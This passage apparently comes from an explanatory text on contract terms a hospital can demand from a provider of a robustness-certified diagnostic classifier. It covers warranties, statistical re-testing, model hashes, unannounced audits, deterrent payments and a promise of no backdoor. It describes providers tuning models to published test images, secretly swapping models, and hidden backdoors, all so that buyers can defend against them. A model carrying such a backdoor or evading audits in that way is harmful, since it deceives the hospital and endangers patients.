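The case is a limited precedent. It ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and none of these accounts mentions a payment to customers. It also concerned sweeping claims. If the hospital's provider advertised a classifier that "cannot be fooled", its 940 certificates at radius 0.5 would not support that claim, since an attacker can make a larger change or use an image without a certificate. But the claim in a certificate is narrow, and may be literally true even if the provider tuned the model to the published images. A regulator would then have to argue that the certificate misled buyers about other images.

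### Contract terms that a buyer can ask for

Unlike the public rules, a contract can give the hospital a precise promise and a way to recover money if the provider breaks it. What a court would award depends on the country and the rest of the agreement, so the hospital needs a lawyer as well as an auditor. These are the main terms to ask for.

The contract should repeat the full claim, including everything that a certificate has to state, as a warranty that it holds for the hospital's own slides. It also needs a rule for deciding whether the provider has kept this promise, because a result slightly below 94% may be due to chance. For example, the provider could promise that the auditor will certify at least 270 of 300 fresh images, drawn after the provider has committed to the model. The provider would fail this test only about 0.2% of the time if the true rate is 94%, and pass it less than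 1% of the time if the true rate is 85%. A model at 90% would pass about half the time, so the test protects the hospital against a large shortfall but not a small one. The contract should also set a separate minimum for certified accuracy in each class.

If the provider breaks the warranty, the hospital can usually claim the difference between what it paid for and what it got. That difference may be hard to prove. A model that is robust on 70% of images instead of 94% may work well until somebody attacks it, so the hospital may have no measurable loss. The contract can avoid this problem by setting a sum for each level of shortfall, though courts in many countries will not enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the harm or to the buyer's legitimate interest.

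**The model's commitment.** The contract should include the commitment or file hash to establish which model the provider sold. For a hosted model, it should also require the signed answers and random seeds that the auditor needs to re-run past queries. Without them, the hospital may be entitled to compensation for a substitution but unable to prove that it happened.

**The right to re-test.** The hospital should be able to test the model at any time, without notice and through ordinary accounts. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors would visit, and Duflo and colleagues note that a factory could have run its pollution filters only for that day. The provider may reasonably ask for a limit on the number of tests and a veto over auditors who work for its competitors, but it should not choose the auditor. The contract can make the provider pay for any test that the model fails. That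 payment covers only the cost of testing, but the tests supply the evidence that the contract's other terms depend on.

The provider should announce any change to the model in advance and keep the old version running until the auditor has finished. If it makes a change without notice, the hospital can end the contract without having to show that the new version is worse. This term works best against careless providers, because one that swaps models in secret will not announce the change.

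**Remedies that cost more than a refund.** A refund alone is a weak deterrent, because a dishonest provider that gets caught only gives back money it should not have earned. Let $P$ be the price, $q$ the chance that the hospital discovers the fraud, and $D$ an extra payment on top of the refund. Ignoring the provider's costs, its expected gain from cheating is

$$(1 - q)P - qD,$$

which is negative only if $D$ is greater than $P(1 - q)/q$. If the hospital has an even chance of discovering the fraud, the extra payment has to exceed the full price. If it has a 90% chance, a ninth of the price is enough. Better testing therefore lets the hospital ask for a smaller payment, which a court is also more likely to enforce.

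A court judgment may be worth nothing if the provider has no assets or is in a country where the hospital cannot enforce it. The hospital can make the extra payment easier to collect by holding back part of the price until after a re-test, or by having a third party hold a deposit. Many software contracts also limit the seller's total liability to the fees paid, which could rule out the extra payment, so the hospital should ask for an exception for false certificates and secret substitutions.

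**A promise that there is no backdoor.** The hospital may never be able to prove a breach by testing, since some backdoors are undetectable. But a backdoor can still be discovered if, for example, an attacker uses it carelessly or an employee reports it. The promise would then give the hospital a claim even if no slide in its records was misclassified. The contract should also state that confidentiality terms do not prevent the provider's employees from reporting fraud. The whistleblower protections in AB 1405 cover people who work for auditors, and those in SB 315 cover people who work for developers of the largest models. An engineer at the hospital's provider would need to rely on other laws.

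**Cover for patients' claims.** The contract can include an indemnity, which is a promise by the provider to reimburse the hospital if a patient sues after a wrong diagnosis. To use it, the hospital will probably have to show that the model's error contributed to the harm, so it should keep the images, the model's answers and a record of what the pathologist did with them. The provider will usually rely on insurance to pay a large claim. Insurers commonly refuse to pay for deliberate fraud, so the hospital should read the policy as well as ask for proof that it exists.
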